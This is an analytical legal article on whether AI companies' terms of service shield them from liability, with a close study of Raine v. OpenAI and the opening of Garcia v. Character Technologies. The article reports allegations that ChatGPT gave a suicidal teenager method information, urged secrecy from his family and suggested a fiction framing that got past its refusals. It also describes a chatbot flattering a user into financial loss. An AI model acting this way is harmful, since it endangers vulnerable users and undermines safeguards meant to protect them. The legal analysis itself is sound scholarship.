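# Intended-use clauses and user-judgement disclaimers as liability shields for generative AI

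## What the clauses say and how they can affect a claim

Generative AI services such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok produce text, images or computer code in answer to a request. Under the companies' written terms, anyone who opens an account agrees that the answers may be wrong, that the user is responsible for checking them, and that some uses are prohibited. Such terms have come up in lawsuits over suicides and over a false accusation of embezzlement.

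A *user-judgement disclaimer* is a statement that output may be wrong and that the user must check it and decide whether to rely on it. An *intended-use clause* sets out what a system is for, or forbids certain uses or users. A *limitation of liability* excludes the company's liability or caps it at a fixed sum. Whether any of these shifts legal responsibility for harm from the company to the user depends heavily on the claim the injured person brings. A court may treat the same sentence as a binding contract term in one lawsuit and as only a safety warning, perhaps a poor one, in another.

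### Five kinds of clause

The mildest clause is the accuracy warning. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users outside Europe, states that "Output may not always be accurate." The company attributes this to the "probabilistic nature of machine learning". A language model composes an answer from likely sequences of words, and a likely sequence can be false. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) has a more pointed warning that answers may contain errors "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity".

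A duty to check the output usually comes next. OpenAI requires users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness", with human review where appropriate, before they use or share it. Anthropic tells users not to rely on output "without independently confirming" it. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover the chatbot Grok, advise users to do their "own thorough research". Both Anthropic and SpaceXSI also make the user responsible for actions the software takes on its own, such as changing files or, in Grok's case, sending messages and dealing with a bank. A duty to check before use is poorly suited to these actions, because the software may have sent a message before the user can check it.

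The terms also restrict who may use the services and for what. Anthropic allows only adults. OpenAI and SpaceXSI allow children from 13 with a parent's permission. OpenAI bans illegal, harmful or abusive activity and any attempt to get around its safety measures. It also bans using output about a person to make decisions that have a legal or material effect on that person, such as decisions on credit, jobs or medical care. Anthropic forbids users to rely on Claude to buy or sell securities. Google (2026), whose general American terms also cover Gemini, tells users: "DON'T RELY ON THE SERVICES FOR MEDICAL, LEGAL, FINANCIAL OR OTHER PROFESSIONAL ADVICE."

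The fourth kind of clause, the "as is" warranty disclaimer, comes from sales law. The glossary in Google's European terms defines a warranty as an "assurance that a product or service will perform to a certain standard". American law reads some warranties into a sale even if the seller never mentions them. The most important is the warranty of merchantability, which means that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. A seller can disclaim these warranties, but under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model sales statute that nearly every state has adopted, a written disclaimer of merchantability must be conspicuous, which explains the capitals. All four companies offer their services "as is" in the United States, and OpenAI adds that any use of output is "at your sole risk".

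The terms also cap the companies' liability. OpenAI limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or the past twelve months' fees. Anthropic's cap is $100 or six months' fees, Google's is $200 or twelve months' fees, and SpaceXSI's is $100 or whatever the user has paid. Google and SpaceXSI lift the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's exclusion of damages extends to negligence and strict liability, "even if the damages are foreseeable", and SpaceXSI disclaims responsibility for personal injury "of any nature whatsoever". Anthropic and SpaceXSI also require individual users to indemnify them, which means covering the company's costs if someone else sues over the user's conduct. OpenAI and Google require this only of businesses.

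Nearly all these provisions include a qualifier such as "to the fullest extent permitted by law". This keeps the whole clause from failing if a court finds part of it unlawful, but it also means that a user cannot tell from the contract how much of the clause applies.

### How common the clauses are

Earlier terms of service followed the same basic pattern as the current contracts. Narayanan (2024), in *Decoding the Digital Fine Print*, looked at 86 generative AI companies with more than 50 employees and found terms of service for 64 of them. All 64 disclaimed warranties and 60 limited the company's liability, but only 13 mentioned any limitation of the tool itself, and 33 gave no intended use.

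In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 documents from nine AI coding tools and found that companies commonly give users both the rights in the output and responsibility for its correctness. Treude argues that this arrangement suits a tool under close human supervision but becomes less convincing as software plans and carries out long tasks alone.

In the most detailed study, *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined six services from the standpoint of a consumer in the EU: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, the Chinese service DeepSeek and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. They wrote 59 questions on matters such as quality promises, prohibited content and liability. Four annotators worked in six different pairs, so that two people read each service's terms. The terms filled 21 documents, in copies archived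 on 6 November 2025. In 57 instances only one annotator in a pair recorded an answer, and in 29 their answers differed. A colleague with experience of legal terms reviewed the documents again with each pair to resolve the discrepancies.

All six sets of terms make the user liable for outputs as well as inputs, and the companies accept no liability for either. The companies don't promise a level of quality or state what the service is designed for. Their documents list prohibited inputs and outputs and leave everything else open. Pandit and colleagues object that users cannot carry the responsibility assigned to them. The company trains the model, writes hidden instructions that accompany each request, and runs filters that users cannot inspect, while a user who gets a bad answer can only reword the question.

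They conclude that the terms are potentially unfair under EU law, but this is an argument about how authorities should apply the law, not a ruling. It is based only on the contracts and leaves out advertising, on-screen notices and technical documentation. Their coding is also sometimes imprecise. For example, they report an "as is" disclaimer in every set of terms except Google's, yet OpenAI's main European contract has none for consumers. The phrase may come from a companion document, since Treude found that OpenAI offers its beta services "as-is".

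### The same service in America and Europe

OpenAI has a separate contract, the *Europe Terms of Use*, for residents of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It contains the same accuracy warning and duty to check, word for word, but its clauses on what happens after an error are very different.

OpenAI provides the service to American consumers "as is" and at their "sole risk", but promises European consumers "reasonable skill and care". The liability cap of $100 or a year's fees applies to everyone in America, but in Europe it applies only to business use, under an addendum. For European consumers, OpenAI instead disclaims responsibility for loss if it has acted with professional diligence, unless the loss resulted from its own breach of the terms or was reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted them. The foreseeability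 exception could be wide, because a company that warns every user about false answers can hardly claim that one was unforeseeable, though it could still dispute that a particular injury was foreseeable.

Where users live also affects how they can pursue a claim. American users must take most disputes to private arbitration, individually and without a jury, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening their account. European users can sue in a local court under local law.

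Google's terms also differ by region. In the European Economic Area, a "legal guarantee" replaces the "as is" clause, and the liability cap of €500 or 125% of a year's fees applies only to business users. The limits don't apply to death or personal injury caused by negligence, an exception missing from the American version. For European consumers, SpaceXSI uses a liability clause almost identical to OpenAI's. The companies offer the same kinds of service in both regions, with the same tendency to make mistakes. They probably use softer wording in Europe because EU law on unfair contract terms would make much of the American wording ineffective.

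### Three routes to a remedy

*Strict product liability* makes a company pay for harm that a defective product causes, without proof that the company was careless. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a cracked bottle in a sound batch. A *design defect* is a flaw in the plan itself. Depending on the state, a court asks whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its risks outweighed its benefits, often by comparing it with a safer design the maker could reasonably have adopted. *Failure to warn* means that the product lacked an adequate warning of a risk its maker knew or should have known about. Bystanders as well as buyers can sue. These rules apply only to products, and companies dispute that a chatbot is one.

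A company commits *negligence* when it harms someone by failing to take the reasonable care it owed them. The claimant has to prove that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. The court judges the company's conduct by considering what it knew, what it tested and what a sensible company would have done about the results. A warning in the terms of service can help either side, because it is some evidence that the company took care and also evidence that it knew of the danger.

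*Consumer protection law* prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a federal ban on such practices. State attorneys general enforce the states' own versions, under which consumers can often sue too. The usual test for deception is whether a statement or omission would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision to buy or use a product. Public authorities can often act before anyone is injured, and a user's promise to accept the risk does not bind them because they have no contract with the company.

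### Six jobs for one clause

In a hypothetical case, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a general-purpose chatbot how to take methotrexate, which patients with her disease take once a week. The chatbot tells her to take her dose every day. She does, and the overdose damages her bone marrow and causes $1 million in losses. When she opened her account, she accepted terms with all five kinds of clause, including a $100 cap on liability.

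The company's lawyers would probably start with waiver, the argument that she gave up her claim by contract. American courts generally hold people to online terms they have never read if the site gave reasonable notice of the terms and the user did something to accept them, such as clicking a button. If she sued only for the price of a poor service, the cap might well hold. But under the American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement* on products liability, disclaimers and waivers neither bar nor reduce a valid claim for physical harm from a new product. The institute is a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law many courts follow. Under that rule, the cap would fail on a claim for bodily injury if the court treated the chatbot as a product.

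The law on waiving negligence claims is less settled. Courts in many states enforce some advance releases of liability for ordinary carelessness, such as those gyms use. But in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to let a hospital rely on a release that a patient had signed on admission, because the public could not do without the service. A waiver also binds only those who agreed to it, so if the woman had passed the chatbot's advice to her sister, her sister would not have waived any claims.

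The same text can also serve as a warning, and then it matters whether anyone sees it. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2020), 543 students joined an invented social network. Its terms of service would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read at an average pace, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 98% missed clauses that included the surrender of a first-born child as payment. A warning that appears only in the terms therefore reaches almost nobody, and a line beneath the chat box reaches more people.

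The content of the terms matters too. Pandit and colleagues found that all six sets of terms mentioned technical risks such as inaccuracy, but none included any information about harm to the user. "Output may not always be accurate" is much less specific than a notice that the chatbot sometimes confuses daily and weekly doses.

Even a good warning may not defeat a design claim. In 1965 the American Law Institute allowed a seller to assume that users would read and heed a warning. By 1998 it had changed its position to say that a warning that leaves much of the risk in place is no substitute for a safer design the maker could reasonably adopt. The woman's lawyers could argue that the chatbot should have checked doses against official drug labels or declined to give doses.

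The company might raise the *misuse defence*, arguing that the harm came from a use it could not reasonably have foreseen. A clause against medical reliance gives this defence little support, because companies rarely prohibit uses they haven't thought of. The lack of any stated purpose weakens it further. If the company presents the chatbot as a tool for every kind of question, it would struggle to show that a medical question falls outside the tool's use. The defence would be stronger if she had spent an hour wearing down the chatbot's refusals, though a court would still want to know how often people do that.

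The clause is a stronger defence when a claim requires *reasonable reliance*, which means acting on a statement when a sensible person in the same position would have done so. If the woman sues for negligent misrepresentation, a claim over false information that someone gave carelessly, she must show that her trust was justified. She had agreed to check the answer and not to treat it as professional advice. If the pharmacist's label on the bottle also read "once weekly", she could well lose that claim. Her design-defect claim does not require her to show reasonable reliance, so the clause would not by itself defeat it.

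Such a clause could still reduce the award. Under *comparative fault*, a court reduces damages by the share of blame that falls on the injured person or on others. If a jury assigns the claimant 30% of the blame for ignoring both the label and the duty to check, a $1 million award becomes $700,000. The contract's choice of law can indirectly affect this sum. Google chooses California law, under which a claimant who is 60% to blame still recovers 40%, here $400,000. SpaceXSI chooses Texas law, under which a claimant who bears more than half the blame recovers nothing. A court would first have to accept that the choice of law covers an injury claim, which the parties would surely dispute.

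A clause may also help determine a system's regulatory category, and therefore what the company had to do before offering it. In the United States, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and the Food and Drug Administration looks for that intention in labels, advertising and other statements. In 2016 Congress exempted certain software that supports clinicians. Among other things, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis of its recommendations so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations.

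OpenAI's *Service Terms* follow that language closely. Users of ChatGPT for Healthcare must exercise independent judgement about a patient "without relying primarily or solely on the output", and must not use the product on medical images, heart traces or genomic sequences. Under the EU AI Act, too, a company's instructions and sales material help determine a system's intended purpose. By the same reasoning, a general chatbot with a clause against medical use may stay outside the device rules if the company's advertising and conduct are consistent with the clause. No medical regulator would then have reviewed the chatbot's dosing advice before the woman with the methotrexate asked for it.

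## Raine v. OpenAI: breaking the terms as a defence to a death claim

OpenAI has already made several of these arguments in a lawsuit over a death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. In its November answer, OpenAI argued, among other things, that Adam had broken its terms of use.

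### The parents' case

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* sets out the parents' allegations, none of which has been tested at trial. Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, and by late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. The parents allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave him technical information about methods. They say it continued the conversation after he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that it assessed his preparations a few hours before his mother found him.

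Much of the complaint concerns ChatGPT's design. The parents allege that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it refused outright to answer questions about self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, which the parents consider impossible to reconcile with the other instructions. In February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The parents also blame features that made the chatbot hard to stop using, such as its memory for personal details and its tendency to agree with him.

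Adam's parents bring seven claims. Four allege design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. The fifth is under California's Unfair Competition Law. The last two are wrongful death, which compensates them for their own loss, and a survival action, which continues the claim Adam would have had if he had lived. They also want a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

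### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. To the extent that the death had any "cause", the company blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted in a Guardian report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*, OpenAI accused Raine of breaking three rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and getting around its safety measures. TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes the clause that forbids users to "bypass any protective measures". OpenAI also cited the clause in which users agree not to treat output as "a sole source of truth or factual information".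 The same sentence in the terms of use puts any use of output at the user's "sole risk".

The main factual points in the rest of the answer, according to a Bloomberg report in Carrier Management, were that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", that he had shown signs of risk for several years before he used it, and that he had told ChatGPT that people around him ignored his cries for help. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

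Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing. He objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

Defendants in California generally have to raise a defence in their answer or risk losing it, so their lawyers tend to plead every defence they might need. The list is therefore weak evidence of which defences OpenAI will press at trial. The "sole source of truth" clause fits this case badly because it is a user-judgement disclaimer aimed at false output. The parents' main complaint is that ChatGPT gave Adam usable information and encouraged him to act on it. Checking that information against another source would not have protected him.

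### Can a contract waive the claim?

Even if Adam had been an adult who accepted every term, the terms would still be subject to Section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the rule against waiving injury claims. The same rule would defeat the $100 cap in the methotrexate example. The American Law Institute's reason is that ordinary buyers lack the information and bargaining power to agree to a fair limit. Its commentary leaves room for well-informed consumers with real bargaining power, perhaps through a consumer group, who give up rights in return for some benefit, but someone who clicks through a sign-up page is far from that.

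A restatement is not legislation, but California's Supreme Court had taken the same view decades earlier in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), an injury case about a home power tool. The court based liability for defective products on tort law instead of the sales contract, partly because it thought manufacturers should not be able to define the scope of their own responsibility.

*Westlye v. Look Sports* (1993) is the closest California precedent on the wording. A skier rented equipment and signed a form accepting it "as is" and taking responsibility for injuries. He was hurt when a binding failed to release in a fall. The Court of Appeal enforced the form against his negligence claim but not his strict product liability claim. OpenAI's "as is" and "sole risk" language is much like that form. If the court follows *Westlye*, the language could matter to the Raines' negligence claims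 but would not help OpenAI against their strict liability claims. Those claims depend on whether a chatbot is a product, and The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service".

Section 2-719(3) of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, lets a seller exclude consequential damages (losses that follow from a defect) unless the exclusion is unconscionable, or grossly unfair. The code presumes that an exclusion is unconscionable for personal injury from consumer goods, but not for commercial losses. California's version makes the exclusion invalid in injury cases unless the seller proves that it is fair. However, a subscription to an online chatbot may not be a sale of goods, and the Raines have not sued for breach of warranty, so the section is mostly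 useful to them as evidence of public policy.

A waiver has the best chance against a negligence claim. *Tunkl*, the case about the hospital release, lists six features of a deal that make such a release invalid: the business is suited to public regulation; the service is important to the public; the company offers it to anyone who qualifies; the company has the stronger bargaining position; it uses a standard contract with no option to pay more for protection against negligence; and customers place themselves or their property under its control. A release can be invalid even if the deal doesn't have all six.

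OpenAI offers ChatGPT to almost everyone on a standard contract, with no such option. It says in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, some of them to navigate healthcare systems, which supports the argument that the service matters to the public. OpenAI's control over users is harder to show, because a ChatGPT user can close the window, unlike a patient under anaesthetic, who can't leave. The parents would say, though, that OpenAI designed the product to stop Adam from wanting to close it. California courts have usually upheld releases for gyms, skiing and other recreation. A chatbot that people use for schoolwork, entertainment and medical questions falls between a gym and a hospital, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

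California law limits even a valid release. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or a violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), a dispute between food companies, the California Supreme Court applied the section to a clause that only limited damages for wilful injury, so the section would also apply to a $100 cap. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a 14-year-old girl with developmental disabilities had drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed a release. The same court refused to enforce the release against a claim of gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care.

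These limits give the Raines a reason to plead more than carelessness. They allege that Altman deliberately bypassed safety protocols to launch GPT-4o sooner, and that executives knew its emotional features would endanger minors. If a jury believed that, the cap would probably fail even on the negligence claims, though it might survive if the jury found only that OpenAI had tested too little.

The words "violation of law" in section 1668 could matter in related lawsuits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts four ChatGPT suits that rely on negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety law is itself evidence of carelessness. The plaintiffs' petition cites California's criminal laws on assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter. In *Capri v. L.A. Fitness* (2006), a Court of Appeal held that a gym's release could not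 cover an injury allegedly caused by breaches of the state's swimming-pool rules. The same reasoning would void a waiver here, but only if the plaintiffs proved that OpenAI had broken one of these laws, which will be much harder than proving a breach of pool rules.

### When the user was a child, or has died

Adam was a minor. California lets minors make most contracts but also lets them cancel, or *disaffirm*, them before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. Section 6710 of the state's Family Code gives the same right to the heirs or personal representative of a minor who dies within that period. The Raines can therefore probably cancel whatever Adam agreed to.

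OpenAI could reply that a minor can't keep the benefits of a contract and reject its burdens. In *E.K.D. v. Facebook* (2012), a federal court in Illinois used that reasoning against teenagers who wanted to avoid Facebook's choice of court while continuing to use the site. The argument is weaker against the parents in *Raine*, whose son has died and no longer benefits from the contract.

OpenAI's reliance on the parental consent rule also creates a problem for it. Its argument that the Raines never gave permission supports its claim of unauthorised use but weakens its claim to a binding waiver. In *Hohe v. San Diego Unified School District* (1990), a California court accepted that a parent can sign a release on a child's behalf. If the Raines had approved Adam's account, OpenAI could argue that they had accepted the terms for him.

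If the contract were cancelled, the ban on self-harm content would remain as an instruction that came with the service, with no more force than a warning label on a ladder. OpenAI could still offer it as evidence that it had warned users or that Adam was partly at fault.

An adult's valid waiver applies directly to a survival action, which is the dead person's own claim. A wrongful death claim belongs to the relatives, so the dead person cannot waive it, but a waiver can still defeat it. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a California court rejected a wrongful death claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who had drowned on a scuba course. By signing the release, he had accepted the risk of the organisers' carelessness, so they had not breached any duty to him, and without a breach his parents had no claim. The Raines have a good answer to this defence because Adam was 16, but the family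 of a 23-year-old would have to challenge the release itself.

### Breaking the rules as misuse

The legal defence of misuse is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word, which covers any use that ignores an instruction. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors consider whether a product was safe when "used or misused" in a way that was intended or reasonably foreseeable. If makers could escape liability by prohibiting whatever they expected to go wrong, they would write longer lists of prohibitions instead of making safer products.

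*LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980) shows how the test works. Ford had sold a sporty car with tyres that were unsafe above 85 miles an hour. A drunk driver drove it at over 100, the tread came off and he died. The owner's manual had called for special tyres for continuous driving above 90. A federal appeals court, applying Louisiana law, still held Ford liable, because a company that promotes a car for its speed has to expect that some people will drive it fast.

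OpenAI has a similar problem with its ban on self-harm content. If the parents describe the company's documents correctly, then a year before Adam died OpenAI was writing and revising rules for how ChatGPT should respond to people who bring up suicide. A company can't easily call a conversation unforeseeable if it has given the chatbot instructions for it, so Edelson's reply is a legal argument as well as a rhetorical one.

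The parental consent rule has the same weakness. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), a summary of later lawsuits, reports that ChatGPT's app carried age ratings of 12+ and 13+. Anyone offering a homework tool to teenagers would expect some of them to sign up without asking a parent. In *Hernandez v. Tokai* (1999), a five-year-old took a disposable lighter from her mother's purse and started a fire that burned her younger brother. The Texas Supreme Court held that the lighter could be defective even though the maker intended it only for adults, so long as a reasonable, safer design existed. It added that makers of adult products need not make all of them safe for children. ChatGPT is an easier case for the plaintiffs because OpenAI intended some teenagers to use it.

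The burden of proof also helps the Raines, though the rule varies by state. In California the plaintiff has to connect the injury to a foreseeable use or misuse. To blame misuse for all of the harm, the defendant has to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause. Misuse that falls short of this can still reduce damages through comparative fault. A jury would judge Adam's share of the fault by what a reasonably careful 16-year-old, not an adult, would have done.

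OpenAI counts the suicide itself as misuse, and on this point the law favours defendants more. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California court explained that a defendant's negligence counts as a cause of the suicide only if it produced an impulse the person could not control. The court was stricter with defendants who had intended to cause serious distress. *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) also favours OpenAI. California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a 24-year-old man before his suicide had no duty to prevent it or to refer him to a professional.

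The Raines will answer that they accuse OpenAI of actively helping Adam, not only of failing to rescue him. They can also rely on the principle that if conduct is careless because a particular act is likely to follow, the defendant can't escape liability because someone then commits that act. A hospital that leaves a suicidal patient beside an open window, for example, can hardly blame the patient for jumping. But California law hasn't settled whether a chatbot company owes its users a duty comparable to a hospital's.

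OpenAI also denies factual causation, an argument that does not depend on the terms. The plaintiff must show that the product was a substantial factor in the death, and it was not one if the death would have happened anyway. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat the claim by themselves, because a victim's existing vulnerability does not excuse a defendant. But a jury could still conclude from them that he would have died without ChatGPT. The full transcripts will probably matter more here than the contract.

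### Referrals to help and a safer design

The 100 referrals to crisis lines and trusted people are OpenAI's best evidence that it took care. Unlike a sentence in the terms of service, they appeared in the conversation when Adam needed them. But they can also be used against the company, because each one tends to show that the system had detected signs of danger.

OpenAI describes about nine months of use, over which 100 referrals average one every two or three days. The parents allege more than 300 chats a day by the end. Comparing the two is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, since many of those chats may have had nothing to do with self-harm. A jury would need to know how often Adam raised the subject without getting a referral. It would also need to know what else the answer contained when he did get one, because advice to call a crisis line is much less useful if practical information about a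 method follows it.

Frequent warnings would help OpenAI most against the failure-to-warn claims. They would help less against the design claims. Under the 1998 *Restatement*, a warning can't replace a reasonable safer design, because people may not receive the warning, pay attention to it or be motivated to follow it. A suicidal user, for example, may not want to follow it.

The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A 16-inch tyre exploded when a mechanic tried to fit it to a 16.5-inch rim. A label on the tyre prohibited this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because competitors already used a stronger tyre edge that would have prevented the explosion. The jury could still weigh the label as one fact in judging the design.

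The Raines can point to OpenAI's earlier product as the safer design. If ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm in 2022, refusal was technically possible in 2025. The parental controls OpenAI added in September 2025, after Adam's death, may also count as evidence. Courts usually exclude evidence of later improvements in negligence cases so that companies aren't punished for making them, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) California's Supreme Court allowed it in strict liability cases.

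OpenAI can reasonably reply that a flat refusal can leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to, and that a chatbot that keeps a person talking may be able to steer them towards help. But a system can also remain sympathetic while withholding information about methods, or alert a parent or another trusted person. The parents will need expert evidence that such a design would have worked without blocking novelists, students and people who want to talk about grief.

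Another difficulty, raised in the National Law Review, is that it may be hard to tie a particular answer to a particular design choice, because nobody programs a language model's answers line by line. The article quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on how little developers understand about why a model chooses certain words. This would be an obstacle if the Raines had to explain each sentence, but they mostly attack choices that people made, such as the 2024 instruction to stay in the conversation. California also makes their task easier than many states do. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design contributed to the injury, the maker has to prove that its benefits outweighed its risks.

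### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, could end the case without any ruling on the terms. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, and it has protected social media companies from many lawsuits over users' posts. The National Law Review expects AI companies to invoke it. However, the law protects a company only against claims over other people's content, and it counts anyone who helps to create or develop content as a provider of it. ChatGPT composes its own answers. OpenAI could argue that they derive from a user's prompts and from text that other people wrote, but by that reasoning nearly all writing would count as somebody else's. The Raines could also rely on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed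 a user's speed. Their claim concerned the company's design rather than anyone's post.

### Where the defences are strongest

A misuse defence is most likely to succeed when the user deliberately evaded safeguards. An adult who knowingly works around repeated refusals is much like someone who removes the guard from a saw. But if thousands of people use the same workaround and the company knows about it, a jury may expect the company to fix it.

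The evidence against Adam is weaker than the phrase "bypass any protective measures" implies. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that he got past some refusals by saying the questions were for a story, and that ChatGPT had given him the idea. If so, the workaround could count against the product's design, and it would be hard to describe as an ingenious attack.

The contract also favours the company more when the user was an adult. Adults can't cancel an agreement because of their age, and *Madison* shows that a release for ordinary negligence can defeat their families' claims as well. A jury may also assign more blame to a 48-year-old than to a boy of 16. These differences could affect many of the other lawsuits. In November 2025, seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI on behalf of six adults and one teenager (Fortune, 2025). Severe mental illness could weaken the company's position,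 because a delusional user may not be able to judge the output as the terms require.

The terms work best against purely financial losses. Since *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), California has generally refused to apply strict product liability to such losses, so buyers must rely on their contract. Suppose a man pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and spends $40,000 on an invention because the chatbot kept praising it. Under OpenAI's American terms he could recover at most a year's fees, or $240, and his duty to check the output would make it hard to show that he reasonably relied on it. He would have a better chance if he could prove fraud or use a consumer protection law that forbids such waivers. Some ChatGPT plaintiffs allege delusions and other psychological harm without physical injury, and it is less clear whether a court would treat their claims like Adam's or like the inventor's.

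At the other extreme are people who never used ChatGPT. One of the plaintiffs is First County Bank, the executor for a woman whose son killed her and then himself after long conversations with the chatbot. She never accepted the terms, so OpenAI has to argue about causation and duty instead. It did so in September 2026 in a Florida lawsuit over a mass shooting at a university. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That defence is stronger than it is in *Raine* because the user committed a crime, but it depends little on the terms of service.

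### The coordinated cases

In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined *Raine* with eleven other California lawsuits under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Five of the eight cases in the original petition concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The plaintiffs who filed the petition wanted one judge to manage their common questions and avoid inconsistent rulings. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank opposed it.

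The order of 3 February 2026 also paused *Raine* while the courts chose a judge for the whole group. Until then, the parties could not file motions over evidence or continue arguing about whether the claims were legally sufficient, which delayed the rulings that would test OpenAI's defences. Coordination may also change how those defences look, because judges and juries will consider the same terms alongside a range of plaintiffs, some of whom are much easier to hold to a contract than a 16-year-old.

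Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over the group of cases. In August 2026 he appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also names Microsoft as a defendant. On 14 October four more people or families sued in San Francisco, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect these cases to join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had convinced the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 1 December 2026). Eight state attorneys general also sued on 14 October, under different laws.

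A related federal case, also over the murder-suicide, has had one ruling. In April 2026, a judge refused to pause the case in favour of the state proceedings, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. The ruling was about which court should go first and did not address the terms of use.

As of early December 2026, no ruling on any of OpenAI's main defences has been reported in the coordinated cases. The courts have yet to decide whether its terms waive a claim for a user's death, whether a conversation about suicide is unforeseeable misuse, whether getting around a safeguard breaks the chain of causation, what effect the referrals have, or whether Section 230 applies. No trial date has been reported. Judge Schulman's rulings will bind only the parties before him, but under the coordination order any appeal will go to California's First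 Appellate District. A published opinion from that court would bind trial judges across the state.

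## Garcia v. Character Technologies: a notice that everything is made up

No court has yet ruled on OpenAI's main defences, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida dealt with some of the same questions in a case over the death of a 14-year-old. The boy had been using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented personalities. Small type in the app read, "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" This one-sentence user-judgement disclaimer appeared on the screen where he was typing, unlike the clauses in OpenAI's terms.

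### The complaint

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies in 2021 after Google, their employer, declined to release a chatbot they had built. Their app lets users talk to ready-made characters or create their own. Megan Garcia alleges in her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) that her son, Sewell Setzer III, started using the app in April 2023, just after he turned 14. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. The conversations became romantic and sexual. He left the school basketball team, lost sleep and spent his snack money on the $9.99 monthly subscription. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing that he used the app.

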